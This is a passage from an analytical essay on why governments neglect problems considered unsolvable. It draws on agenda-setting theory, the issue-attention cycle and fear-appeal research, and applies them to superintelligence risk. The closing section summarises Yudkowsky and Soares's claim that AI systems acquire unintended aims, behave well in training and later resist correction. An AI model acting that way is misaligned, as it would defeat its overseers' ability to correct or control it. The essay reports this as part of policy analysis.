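Charles O. Jones, a political scientist who wrote a book about the act in 1975, thought it demanded more than government and industry knew how to do. The act is hard to reconcile with the stronger version of Kingdon's claim, in which attention rises and lasts only when policymakers know that a solution exists. It also counts against his test of technical feasibility, at least as specialists would normally apply it. The public mood seems to have mattered more. About 20 million Americans had taken part in the first Earth Day that April, and Muskie, who hoped to run for president, was competing with Richard Nixon to look tough on pollution.

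The act fits Kingdon's main claim much better. Congress had no technical solution, but it could vote on a proposal that set a numerical emission limit, a deadline and a fine. Emission limits were already a familiar tool, and Muskie's subcommittee had been working on air pollution since 1963. The problem was "unsolvable" only in the weakest sense of the word, that nobody yet knew how to solve it. Eugene Houdry, a French engineer, had patented a catalytic converter for cars in the 1950s, but engineers still lacked one that would survive years of driving at a tolerable price.

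Regulators could also measure success by analysing a car's exhaust on a test stand, and they could keep a car that failed in 1975 off the market. A law that required developers to make superintelligent AI safe by a certain date would have no equivalent test.

This case can refute the idea that legislators never act without a technical solution. We can't use it to estimate how often they do, since it is only one case, and one that people remember because it worked reasonably well.

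### A rival account of neglect

Missing solutions matter much less in Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner's explanation. They argue that because attention is limited, officials stick to their current priorities while signs of trouble build up elsewhere. Then something forces officials to look, and they respond to years of warnings in a rush, often too strongly. This pattern of long stability and sudden change is called punctuated equilibrium. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* says the theory has to explain why the same institutions produce a great many small adjustments and also a fair number of radical breaks with the past.

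A simplified version of the mechanism looks like this. Let *A* be the strength of all the warnings that have piled up since officials last acted, and let *C* be the resistance that a new issue has to overcome. The government's response *R* is

$$R_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } A_t < C \\ A_t & \text{if } A_t \ge C \end{cases}$$

Suppose warnings accumulate at 2 units a year and officials act only when the total exceeds a resistance of 9. They do nothing for four years, then produce a response of 10 in the fifth. A government that responded proportionately would produce a response of 2 every year. Jones and Baumgartner would expect the fifth-year response to exceed 10, because politicians and journalists copy one another once an issue is fashionable.

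Van Assche (2011), in *When do new issues appear*, calls the two sources of this resistance cognitive and institutional friction. People are slow to change their minds about what matters, and rules such as committee stages and vetoes slow them down further. This friction would lead officials to neglect a problem, whether or not it was solvable, until the pressure was great enough.

The theory has better statistical support than Kingdon's. Yearly changes in spending on each policy area include far more tiny changes, fewer moderate ones, and more enormous ones than a bell curve would. We would expect a bell curve if governments responded smoothly to many independent signals. Researchers have found this uneven pattern in the United States and seven other countries, as Cairney and Jones note, and some call it a general law of public budgets. In 2003 Jones, Tracy Sulkin and Heather Larsen found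 that the pattern was milder in congressional hearings and the introduction of bills than in budgets. That makes sense if it is easier to talk about a problem than to commit money to it.

However, the shape of a budget does not show what causes the friction. A missing solution could be one cause, which would make Kingdon's explanation part of the friction explanation. Budget data also leave out the most relevant cases, because a danger that no government has ever addressed has no budget line.

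The two accounts differ more clearly about what happens when a problem finally gets attention. Kingdon expects officials to choose from proposals that specialists have spent years preparing. Baumgartner and Jones think drastic change can sometimes happen with much less preparation, especially if the issue moves to a committee or agency with no commitment to the existing policy. If they are right, officials who have almost entirely neglected a danger that experts call unsolvable, without funding even a modest research programme, could quickly impose severe restrictions or a ban.

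### Attention and decision

The evidence that officials ignore problems *because* no solution exists is weak. The Belgian ministers and a few Danish candidates describe something like it, so it does happen, but nobody has measured how much attention problems lose as a result. The stronger claim, that attention cannot last without a known solution, is probably false. Swedish officials took up climate change before they knew what to do about it, and Congress spent years on car exhaust before anyone could clean it up. There is better evidence that conflict, elections and competition from other issues explain whose concerns get attention.

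The evidence is somewhat better that missing solutions prevent decisions. It is moderate for the claim that officials need a proposal before they decide. Kingdon's insiders said they do, Walker's three safety laws fit the claim, and even the Clean Air Act had a workable legal design. But part of this claim is true almost by definition, since a legislature can't vote on a bill that nobody has written. The claim that officials need a *technical* solution before they decide has much less support, and the Clean Air Act is a clear counterexample.

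## Does interest fade once people see what a solution would cost?

Officials sometimes take up a problem before anyone knows how to solve it, but they may not stay interested for long. The best-known account of how interest fades is *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), by the American economist Anthony Downs. He thought that public interest in most domestic problems rises and falls in a regular pattern that has little to do with whether the problems get better or worse. He called this pattern the issue-attention cycle.

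### From alarm to boredom

The cycle begins with a pre-problem stage, in which experts may be worried but the public has barely noticed. Downs thought conditions were usually at their worst then, as with racism, poverty and malnutrition in the United States. A dramatic event, such as the riots in American cities from 1965 to 1967, then leads to "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm". People become worried about the problem and confident that the country can soon fix it. Over time they realise how much real progress would cost, and their interest gradually declines. By then another issue is usually entering the stage of alarmed discovery. The old issue enters a post-problem stage, which Downs called "a twilight realm of lesser attention", and returns to the news only now and then.

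The enthusiasm depends on people's belief that they can solve the problem without changing much else. Without that belief, they would still be alarmed but would have little reason for enthusiasm. Downs thought American voters pressed their leaders to claim that every problem could be solved. He also thought voters tended to assume at first that nearly every problem had a technological solution, which would cost money but wouldn't change how anyone lived.

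In Downs's account, people stop believing that a problem can be solved without much sacrifice when they learn who benefits from the existing situation. Cars cause smog and traffic jams, but millions of people like being able to drive where they want. Many well-off white Americans wanted to live apart from poor and Black people, so opening the suburbs to everyone would have taken away something they valued. The cost of a solution therefore includes sacrifices by large groups of people as well as money.

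This makes his theory a poor match for the claim that governments neglect problems with no known solution. The discouraged citizens in his account know roughly what would work but don't want to do what it would require. Their problem is "unsolvable" only in the sense that they find the solution unacceptable, just as a speed limit of ten kilometres an hour would be an unacceptable way to end road deaths.

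Downs expected only some problems to go through the cycle, generally those that have three features to some degree. First, the problem directly affects only a minority, usually less than 15 percent of the population. Second, the arrangements that cause it benefit a majority or a powerful minority. For example, car owners and the highway lobby gained from rules that kept fuel taxes from paying for public transport. Third, the problem is not exciting in itself, or has stopped being so, as happened with the troubles of American cities once television no longer showed riots every night. Health care costs and inflation, which Shepard (2026) reported as major worries in *Americans See Health Care Costs, Inflation as Big Problems Facing the Nation*, lack the first feature because they affect almost every household.

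Agencies and programmes created at the peak of interest usually continue after it declines. Downs's example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the US government set up in 1964 for its "War on Poverty". It was still running in 1972, when poverty had faded as a public issue, and he thought many of its programmes had been quite successful despite having far less money than they needed. Congress replaced the office a few years later, but Head Start, the preschool programme it had launched, continued for decades afterwards.

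### Looking for the cycle in government records

Downs based the cycle on his impressions of American politics. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, looked for it in changes to the structure of the US federal government. They preferred this measure to budgets, which can grow without political interest when more people qualify for a benefit. They used the government's official manual to code 2,071 events between March 1933 and July 1982 in which an organisation was created, abolished or replaced.

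Almost every policy area had a decade when activity was clearly highest. For the environment it was the 1970s, with 67 percent of all events. Activity on natural resources was spread much more evenly, with 29 percent in the 1970s and 26 percent in the 1930s. This is weaker support for Downs than it may seem, because any series that varies at all has a highest decade.

There was more support for Downs's claim that activity stays higher after the peak than before it. Peters and Hogwood could check this in five policy areas, where activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before. The comparison somewhat favours the later years, since their "1930s" lasted less than seven years and their "1970s" ran until mid-1982. On a per-year basis, transport activity fell slightly, from about 2.2 events a year before its 1960s peak to about 1.8 after it, while welfare, which peaked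 in the same decade, was still about twice as active afterwards.

They also compared these events with 79 Gallup polls that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. In seven of twelve policy areas, government activity peaked in the same decade as public concern, and in four it peaked in the following decade. Welfare was the only area where government activity peaked first. Officials seem to have responded to public worry, sometimes after a delay, but data grouped by decade can't show why the worry went away.

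Studies of Canada have been less favourable to Downs. In 1997 Michael Howlett published a test that used time series on nuclear energy and acid rain, covering both the public and government agendas from 1977 to 1992. He found little support for Downs's cycle or for the rival model of punctuated equilibrium.

*The Nature of Legislative Representation in Canada, Part 1* (Dyck, Blidook and Soroka, 2005) examined about 19,000 questions that members of the Canadian parliament put to ministers between 1988 and 1999. If interest rises quickly and fades slowly, the month-to-month changes should include a few large rises and many small falls. The researchers found only a slight skew in this direction across 25 topics. They suspected that attention shifts more readily in Question Period than in public opinion, so members may drop a subject abruptly. They found much stronger evidence of punctuated equilibrium.

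### The environment after 1972

Downs wrote the essay partly to predict what would happen to public interest in the environment. He expected interest to fade more slowly than usual because pollution was easy to see, threatened nearly everyone and could be blamed on a small number of polluters.

He was partly right about the public. A review of a decade of opinion polls, published in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, found that people had largely stopped naming pollution as one of the country's biggest problems. But support for protecting the environment had held up.

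Downs's forecast was least accurate about government. Breeman, Timmermans and de Vries (2009), in *Political Attention to Environmental Issues*, summarise American research which found that public interest had clear peaks and declines, but political attention did not disappear, and environmental policymaking became fairly stable once institutions existed to carry it out. Congress passed another major clean air law in 1990, twenty years after the Clean Air Act of 1970. Breeman and his co-authors think Downs paid too much attention to politicians who follow the public mood and too little to institutions. But Downs had said that institutions survive, so he mainly underestimated how much they would go on doing.

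Their own data from the Netherlands show the same difference between talk and law. Environmental coverage in the newspaper *NRC* declined steadily from 1990, then rose sharply in 2006 when Al Gore's climate film *An Inconvenient Truth* reached Dutch cinemas. Coalition agreements, which parties write when they form a government together, gave the environment the most space in 1989 and only about 1 to 3 percent of their policy content afterwards. Yet the government introduced new fuel taxes in 1992, created environmental agencies in 1995, accepted emissions trading in 2004 and adopted a series of European Union directives in 2007. Environmental laws became a larger share of all legislation while politicians were talking about the subject less.

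European law explains part of this, since a growing number of the Dutch laws referred to it. A government that has agreed to binding rules has to keep legislating whether or not its voters are interested. Public attention can also recover. News coverage of climate change rose substantially between 1996 and 2010 in countries on every continent, which is hard to reconcile with a long decline in attention.

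### Discouraged, bored or satisfied

Interest in a problem may fall because people have learned what a solution would cost and given up, but it may also fall because they are bored or think the problem has been solved. A decline alone therefore doesn't show that cost was the reason. Downs's account included boredom, along with discouragement and a feeling of threat that makes people push the subject out of their minds. He thought most people felt some combination of the three.

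Surveys could help separate the causes of fading interest. Someone discouraged by cost should still call the problem serious but be less willing to pay for a solution than before. Someone who is bored might support the same policy at the same price but have stopped reading about it. Someone who believes the problem has been solved should say the danger has fallen or the government is dealing with it.

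Boredom can work very fast. Jarić, Correia and colleagues (2023), in *Transience of public attention in conservation science*, report that after a trophy hunter killed Cecil, a well-known lion in Zimbabwe, public interest fell by two-thirds in about a week. Few people could have worked out the cost of ending trophy hunting in that time. Interest in "climategate", a controversy over emails stolen from climate scientists, halved in six days and was down to a tenth of its peak within three weeks. This is close to a constant rate of decay,

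$$A(t) = A_0 \times 2^{-t/6}$$

where *A*₀ is attention at the peak and *t* is the number of days since then. After 21 days the formula gives 9 percent. Most of these figures come from online activity, such as searches, so they track curiosity better than they track political concern. An event can also leave interest permanently higher than it was before, even after most of the spike has gone.

There is also some evidence that interest fades because people are satisfied. A later article in Resources argued that once Americans agreed on the goal of a clean environment, they left the methods to their elected representatives and turned to other things. They wanted toxic waste sites cleaned up, but most knew nothing about the details of the law that paid for the cleanup. This kind of decline can be a sign of success if the representatives are doing the work, but if they aren't, voters may not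 find out for years.

Interest can also fall because another problem seems more urgent. In the Netherlands, public concern about the environment declined in early 2009, during the financial crisis, although experts were calling global warming more urgent than before. People may have thought climate policy was too expensive in a recession, or they may have been worrying about the economy instead.

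Jarić and colleagues, citing Pralle's work, note that attention falls faster when people think a problem has been solved and also when attempts to solve it have clearly failed. A campaigner would need to know which had happened, because news of progress might encourage people who had given up but reassure those who thought the problem was solved that they could stop caring. None of the tests of Downs's theory described here measured what people thought a solution would cost, so his central explanation has much less support than the rise and fall in attention it is supposed to explain.

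### Has attention to AI risk followed the cycle?

AI risk has some of Downs's three features. Most people do not suffer from the danger of superintelligence, because no such system exists. This danger therefore lacks victims like those of poverty, who keep complaining after everyone else has lost interest. But people who believe the warnings expect to be victims themselves, so they have a stronger personal reason to stay interested than most Americans had with poverty.

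AI development also benefits powerful groups, including the companies that build it and their investors, and many ordinary people find AI useful. How much the public would have to give up depends on the policy. A ban on superintelligence that left existing systems alone would take away little that people already have. They might lose future benefits, such as new medicines, but people usually mind that less than losing something they already have, such as a car. The companies would lose the product they hope to build, so they have more reason than the public to resist.

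AI is also more exciting than most policy problems, since new systems keep appearing and some surprise people. But warnings about AI may become dull if experts repeat them for years and nothing terrible happens.

Alarmed discovery is the stage of Downs's cycle that fits AI alignment least well. Downs thought alarm "invariably" came with confidence that society could do something effective quickly, but experts who say that nobody knows how to align a superintelligent system raise alarm without offering that confidence. People might then be discouraged from the start, or they might avoid later disappointment because nobody had promised them an easy solution. Downs's essay gives no reason to think either outcome is more likely.

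Polls show a jump in concern about AI but so far no decline. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 percent in late 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and the open letter calling for a pause. It was still 50 percent in June 2025.

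Fear of losing work to machines has grown more recently. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27 percent of American workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. Gallup had found 22 percent in 2023. News coverage of AI has also risen sharply, according to several studies cited in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025).

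These figures count against the idea that the public lost interest in AI after 2023. They are weak evidence about interest in superintelligence, though, because Pew's question covers everything from chatbots to surveillance and Gallup's is about jobs. Concern is also different from attention, as the environmental polls showed. People can keep telling pollsters they are worried about AI while rarely thinking about it.

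AI ranked well below other issues before the American midterm elections of November 2026. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, found that the economy, health care and the Iran war led voters' priorities. EconoTimes reported in *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) that an AP-NORC survey put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI. But a low ranking in one year does not show that interest fell, and AI may never have been near the top of voters' concerns.

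In a separate poll that EconoTimes mentioned, 72 percent of respondents opposed an AI data centre in their community. Disputes over data centres could keep the larger danger from AI in the news. On Sweden's main public television news programme between 1961 and 2010, heavy coverage of one environmental issue tended to coincide with more coverage of others. But more coverage of AI's dangers may not influence lawmakers, who in Schiff's study followed public discussion of AI only on economic issues.

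## How do people react when told that nothing can be done?

Someone who hears that nothing can be done about a danger might stop thinking about it or decide that it isn't real. Either reaction could help explain why governments neglect problems called unsolvable, since officials would hear from fewer voters who wanted action. Psychologists have looked for both reactions, mostly with messages about climate change and health. They have fairly good evidence that people are more willing to act against a threat when they think something will work, but much weaker evidence that hopeless messages make people deny the threat.

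### Dire warnings with and without a solution

The best-known evidence for denial comes from two experiments that Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer of the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2011. They thought that frightening climate messages might conflict with "just-world belief", the idea that the world is basically fair and people get what they deserve. A disaster that will hurt children who did nothing to cause it is hard to reconcile with this belief, and someone who holds it strongly can resolve the conflict by doubting the disaster.

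The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* describes an experiment with 97 Berkeley undergraduates. Researchers first measured the students' political attitudes, climate scepticism and just-world beliefs. Each student later read one of two articles, which opened with the same facts about warming. One then described the devastation that could follow, and the other described how technology might reduce emissions. Students with strong just-world beliefs became more sceptical after the dire article and less sceptical after the one about technology. Students with weak just-world beliefs did not react this way.

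The other experiment had 45 online volunteers. According to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, half unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the other half worked on sentences with the opposite message. All of them watched alarming climate videos. Those who had unscrambled the reassuring sentences were more sceptical about climate change afterwards and less willing to reduce their own emissions. The experiment tests the effect of just-world belief, not hopelessness, because none of the volunteers saw a solution.

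Both samples were too small to detect anything but a large effect. When an experiment has *n* people in each of two groups, the smallest difference it has an 80 percent chance of detecting is roughly

$$d_{\min} \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

where *d* is measured in standard deviations, a unit for how much people's answers vary. This gives about 0.57 for the 97 students and 0.84 for the 45 volunteers. Later climate experiments usually find shifts of a few points on a 100-point scale. If answers on such a scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, a shift of 2.5 points is only 0.1 standard deviations, and a researcher would need about 1,570 people in each group to detect it reliably. When a very small experiment does find a clear effect, it has often overestimated the effect or found it by luck.

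Feinberg and Willer came to share this worry. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021), they and their coauthors called the original studies underpowered and proposed new versions with 6,860 participants in total. Some of the same researchers then worked on a broader test, *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026). Five replications with 3,216 participants found limited evidence that three highly cited kinds of message persuaded people. In a further test of the ten most-cited kinds on 13,544 Americans, six changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none of the ten increased donations to environmental causes. If the most-cited climate messages do so little, one dire article is unlikely to cause much denial.

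Another problem is that the dire article Feinberg and Willer's students read left out solutions without saying that none existed. A reader could still assume that engineers were working on the problem.

### Fear and the ability to act

Health researchers have a more detailed account of why people reject frightening messages. In the extended parallel process model, which Kim Witte published in 1992, people first judge how bad a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. *Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19* gives the example "How likely am I to contract COVID-19?" People ignore the message if the threat seems small, but if it seems serious, they become afraid and consider whether the recommended action would work and whether they could do it.

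People who think they have an effective response try to control the danger, perhaps by getting vaccinated, while people who think they have none try to control their fear. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* lists avoiding the subject, playing down the threat and rejecting the message among the ways they do this. The model therefore predicts that a severe threat with no remedy will produce the most denial.

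Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, support part of this. In 2000 Witte and Mike Allen found that defensive reactions were most common when a message was very frightening and gave people little reason to think they could protect themselves. But the correlations were weak, mostly between 0.1 and 0.2.

In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues published a larger analysis of 248 samples and 27,372 people. On average, frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. The effect was 0.43 when the message also assured people that they could do something about the threat, and 0.21 when it didn't. Frightening messages therefore still worked without that assurance, and the researchers found no circumstances in which they backfired.

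Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok had used stricter criteria in 2013. They included only experiments that varied the threat and the effectiveness of the response independently and then measured what people did. In the six studies that qualified, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when people had an effective response (by 0.31 standard deviations), and a more effective response helped only when the threat was high (by 0.36). This is closer to Witte's prediction, though the evidence is limited by the small number of studies.

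In most of this research, the message without a remedy just doesn't mention one. A few experiments go further, including one from 1976 in which Ronald Rogers and Ronald Mewborn told some students that the precautions against smoking-related disease, car accidents and venereal disease worked well, and told others that they worked badly. Students who heard that the precautions worked well were more inclined to take them. But it is sensible to decline a useless precaution, and someone who does so may still believe in the danger.

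Health messages also concern things that one person can do alone, such as stopping smoking, but nobody can take a personal precaution against superintelligence. A person who fears it can only support action by governments or companies, so the relevant question is whether that person believes these institutions could prevent the danger. When a speaker says that nobody can align superintelligence but governments could forbid it, the listener can still consider supporting a ban. Witte's model predicts avoidance only if the listener thinks the ban would fail too.

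### Fatalism about climate change

Climate change is a closer comparison, because one person's efforts make almost no difference to it. Surveys of more than 50,000 people in 48 countries show that those who see climate change as a danger are more likely to change their behaviour and to accept paying for a remedy, while those who believe it is unstoppable are less likely to do either. The surveys can't show whether the belief or the reluctance came first, because people who don't want to pay may find it comforting to think that paying would be pointless.

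The type of fear may matter too. In a survey of 418 people in the UK, those who felt more fear supported climate policy more, while those who felt more dread supported it less. This may be because people feel dread when they expect something bad and see no way to avoid it. However, this survey has the same weakness as the larger ones.

The largest experiment avoided this weakness by assigning messages at random. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven approaches on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" message meant to cause negative emotions. Its largest effect by far was to raise the share of people willing to post climate information on social media, by 12.1 percentage points. The researchers wrote in Scientific American that, on average, the message did not affect belief in climate change or support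 for climate policy.

That average includes people who had been sceptical or unsure, with a belief of 65 or less on a 100-point scale, and the message seemed to reduce their support for policy. This result is less certain than the averages because the researchers estimated these earlier beliefs rather than measuring them. The message also reduced the number of trees people earned in a tedious number-checking task, though this may be partly because reading it used up time. A message about successful collective action did better, strengthening belief even among sceptics and increasing support for policy among people with at least a moderate belief in climate change.

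Other studies suggest that alarm alone does little to increase support for climate policy. In two experiments in Spain, Rodon, Guinjoan and Estruch-Garcia (2026, *The Limits of Alarm*) found that information about future climate scenarios had no significant effect on support for public climate programmes or willingness to contribute money. The economist Stefanie Stantcheva and colleagues surveyed 40,000 people in 20 countries. Videos explaining how climate policies work increased support for them, but videos showing only the effects of climate change did not. People also supported a policy more when they thought it would reduce emissions without hurting poor households or their own.

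This is probably the best evidence that a solution matters to the public, but it concerns support for a policy, not belief in the problem or attention to it. Support for climate policy did not change among the viewers who saw only floods and droughts.

Good news can also make people relax. Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding reported in 2016 that an optimistic message about carbon emissions motivated people less than a pessimistic one because it made them feel less at risk. It did not make them feel more able to help. But there are many ways to give people hope. *Hopium or empowering hope*, a meta-analysis, sorted 33 attempts to create hope in climate experiments into six categories. The most common, with 12 attempts, suggested that society could deal with the problem, for example by describing solar panels or recent laws, which differs from telling people that things are already getting better.

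### Denying a problem because of its remedy

Offering a solution is also risky, because people who dislike it may start to doubt the problem. Campbell and Kay (2014) reported four studies of this reaction in *Solution Aversion*. One, a correlational study, suggested that Republicans doubted climate science partly because the usual remedies conflicted with their values.

Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) reports that the other three were experiments with between 120 and 188 participants each. In the climate experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees during the century, along with a proposed remedy. When the remedy was a carbon tax or other regulation, 22 percent of Republicans accepted that temperatures would rise by at least that much. When the remedy relied on the free market, such as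 green technology, 55 percent did. The remedy made no difference to Democrats' answers.

Campbell and Kay found a similar reaction to air pollution that harms the lungs. They then used violent home break-ins to test whether liberals would do the same with a problem whose usual remedy offended them. People who favoured gun control thought break-ins were less frequent when the proposed remedy was to loosen gun laws than when it was to tighten them.

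The 33-point difference among Republicans is very large by the standards of the climate experiments, and the sample was small. If 30 Republicans had read each version, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 56 points. The experiment also compared the two remedies only with each other, so we can't tell whether proposing regulation made Republicans more doubtful or proposing the free market made them less so.

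Related studies mostly support solution aversion, though they don't repeat the original experiment exactly. Graham Dixon and others found that conservatives accepted climate change more readily when a message emphasised free-market solutions, according to the Niskanen Center, an American think tank. In 2020 Risa Palm, Toby Bolsen and Justin Kingsland found that people trusted climate scientists less after a message about the need to change behaviour or policy, a result cited in *Preregistration*, the plan for a larger study of such trust. However, Voelkel and colleagues found that the ten messages they tested worked about equally well for supporters of both American parties. The effect is probably real, but smaller than the original figures suggest.

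### What this means for a ban

When a campaigner says that superintelligence could kill everyone and must therefore be banned, AI engineers, investors and people who distrust regulation have reasons to resist the ban. Campbell and Kay's results suggest that some of them will doubt the danger rather than accept it and argue for a different policy. People who already dislike AI companies may find the same warning more believable because they like the remedy. A call for a ban could therefore divide people over the danger according to whether they support the ban, even if average belief in the danger stayed the same.

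Leaving the ban out may not prevent this. Campbell and Kay argued that people react to the solutions they already associate with a problem, so somebody who has heard of the campaign to stop superintelligence may think of it whenever an expert mentions the danger. Offering more than one remedy may help, as may making clear that a ban would not affect existing AI products, though nobody seems to have tested either.

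Fear may do little to make people accept a ban. Bilén, Sundemo and Löfgren (2025), in *Climate Doom and Policy Support*, registered plans for an experiment with 10,000 Americans that measures support for mild climate policies and harsher ones, such as bans on fossil fuels, separately. They predicted that projections of climate damage would increase support for the mild policies but not change support for the harsher ones.

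### Message experiments on AI

The most useful published experiments on AI risk are three that Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported in 2025, with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its present harms, or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about present harms, which still worried them more. People did not dismiss the prospect of disaster, at least in the short time the experiments covered.

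But a headline about catastrophe is not a claim that the catastrophe is unavoidable. No published experiment from 2023 to 2026 appears to have isolated hopelessness about AI, or to have compared hopeless, hopeful and prohibition messages with one another. A suitable experiment would give everyone the same warning about superintelligence and change only what followed it:

| Version | What it tells people about alignment | What it tells people about government |
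|---|---|---|
| Warning only | Nothing | Nothing |
| Hopeful | Researchers expect to solve it in time | Nothing |
| Technically hopeless | Nobody will solve it in time | Nothing |
| Completely hopeless | Nobody will solve it in time | No policy can prevent the danger |
| Prohibition | Nobody will solve it in time | A ban can prevent the danger |

Comparing responses to the technically hopeless version and the warning alone would show the effect of pessimism about alignment by itself. The completely hopeless and prohibition versions make the same claim about alignment, so any difference in responses to them would come from what people heard about government. Researchers would need to ask separately whether people believed the danger was real, supported action, and wanted to read more, because a message could easily raise one of these and lower another. They would also have to ask again some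 weeks later, since avoidance may take time to appear.

### From the public to legislators

Most of these experiments measure what members of the public think just after reading a short text. Legislators may react differently because they have more power to act. A voter who fears superintelligence can do little beyond writing letters and voting, while a legislator can draft a bill or question a minister. According to Witte's model, that power should make the legislator less likely to avoid the subject. But a legislator can't pass a law alone, and one country can't bind the others, so some legislators may feel as powerless as their voters.

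Legislators may be more prone than the public to solution aversion. *Ideological polarization on anthropogenic climate change is stronger among politicians* found that politicians in eight countries were more divided by ideology than citizens over whether humans are causing climate change. In an experiment with 954 Danish local politicians, Martin Baekgaard and colleagues found in 2019 that many misread simple figures about public and private services when the correct answer went against their views. A politician who opposes regulation could be at least as quick as a voter to find fault with evidence for a ban.

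Legislators also have more reason to hide what they think than participants in an anonymous survey do. A legislator who believes the warning may call it exaggerated in public because an AI company employs many people in the district. Others may have no strong opinion but take up the subject because a rival has. Some of the Danish candidates in 2021 felt they had to do this with problems they thought impossible to solve.

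The public's reactions can still reach legislators indirectly. If warnings about AI affected people as the doom message did in the 63-country experiment, voters would share them widely without becoming more supportive of any particular policy. Legislators would then receive many messages from worried voters who weren't asking for any specific action.

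## Does calling alignment hopeless make AI risk a matter of fate or of human choice?

Worried voters can ask a legislator for something specific only if they think somebody could prevent the harm. The political scientist Deborah Stone argued that this belief turns a misfortune into a political issue. Her 1989 *Political Science Quarterly* article, *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas*, describes politics as partly a contest between stories about who or what causes a harm.

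### Stone's four kinds of cause

Stone sorted these stories by asking two questions. Did somebody guide the action that led to the harm? And did anybody intend the result? The answers give four kinds of cause, shown here mostly with examples from Maricopa Community Colleges' *Developing Causal Stories*:

| | Nobody intended the result | Somebody intended the result |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody guided the action | Accidental: a hurricane floods a town | Mechanical: an official applies a strict rule without using any judgment |
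| Somebody guided the action | Inadvertent: a law meant to raise reading and maths scores pushes art and music out of schools | Intentional: a company goes on selling cigarettes after learning that they are harmful |

Mechanical causes are the hardest to picture. Stone later described them as including things "designed, programmed, or trained by humans to produce certain consequences" and people who automatically carry out someone else's will.

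Stone argues that people put up with a harm while they attribute it to nature or fate, and expect government to act only after they come to see it as something humans can control. Kingdon drew a similar distinction between conditions and problems, but Stone added that a condition becomes a problem when somebody wins acceptance for a new story about its cause. People who want action argue that the harm is not accidental, and people who would have to pay for the action argue that it is. Stone called such disputes "fights about the possibility of control and the assignment of responsibility" (quoted in Warnement, 2015, *Defining, Explaining and Testing the Role of Focusing Events in Policy Change*). *Advocates' Use of Science*, a set of MIT class notes on Stone's article, points out that the choice of cause also decides who has to change.

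Stone's theory combines where a harm comes from with whether anyone can prevent it, but the two can vary separately. Measles comes from nature, yet people have been able to prevent it with a vaccine since the 1960s. *Measles, Media and Memory* applies Stone's categories to two newspapers and finds that the newspapers at first described measles as an accident of nature that people could now avoid. Later they blamed parents who didn't understand vaccination and politicians who cut budgets, and finally people who deliberately spread or believed misinformation. A causal story also doesn't determine which policy will follow. Stone associated stories of intentional cause with conservatives, yet the federal government's role in vaccination grew over the same period.

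AI is the reverse of measles. Everyone agrees that people make it, but some people think nobody can prevent what it will do.

### Car deaths and car design

Until the 1960s, most Americans blamed car deaths on bad luck or bad driving. Carmakers were happy with that explanation, and safety campaigns urged drivers to take more care.

A few researchers studied what injured people in crashes separately from what caused the crashes. Hugh DeHaven, who had survived a mid-air collision as a trainee pilot in 1917, studied people who lived through falls of 50 to 150 feet. He reported in 1942 that the human body can survive enormous forces if something spreads them out. In a car crash, the driver hits the inside of the car a fraction of a second after the first impact, and a rigid steering column could go through the driver's chest. Engineers could design a column that collapsed on impact, even though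 nobody could stop every driver from making mistakes.

In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), the lawyer Ralph Nader accused carmakers of knowing about such dangers and spending their money on styling instead. His accusation presented the deaths as close to what Stone calls intentional. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate Nader, and in March 1966 its president had to apologise at a Senate hearing. Congress then passed a law that let the federal government set safety standards for new cars, with no votes against it in either house, and President Johnson signed it in September.

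The case fits Stone's theory fairly well, but bad driving, the earlier explanation, was already a human cause rather than fate. The new story shifted responsibility for the deaths from about 100 million drivers to a handful of companies, which Congress could regulate much more easily. It is hard to say how much this story contributed, because road deaths had also risen from about 36,000 in 1960 to 51,000 in 1966, and the detectives had given the newspapers a scandal.

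Nader did not have to show that drivers would improve, because people could also prevent deaths by designing safer cars. People who think alignment is hopeless can similarly argue that even if nobody can make a superintelligent system safe, somebody still has to decide to build it.

### What Yudkowsky and Soares claim

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky helped to found. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that developers cannot choose the aims that AI systems acquire in training. A system may behave well in training because its aims happen to produce good scores, then pursue the same aims in ways nobody wanted once it has more power. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to the human taste for sweetness, which evolved because sugar provided energy but now also draws people to drinks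 with no calories.

Engineers normally deal with such surprises by fixing what went wrong and trying again. Yudkowsky and Soares think this will fail with superintelligence, because developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to resist correction. The first real test would come with a system strong enough to resist, and if the methods failed then, everyone would die. They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repairs.

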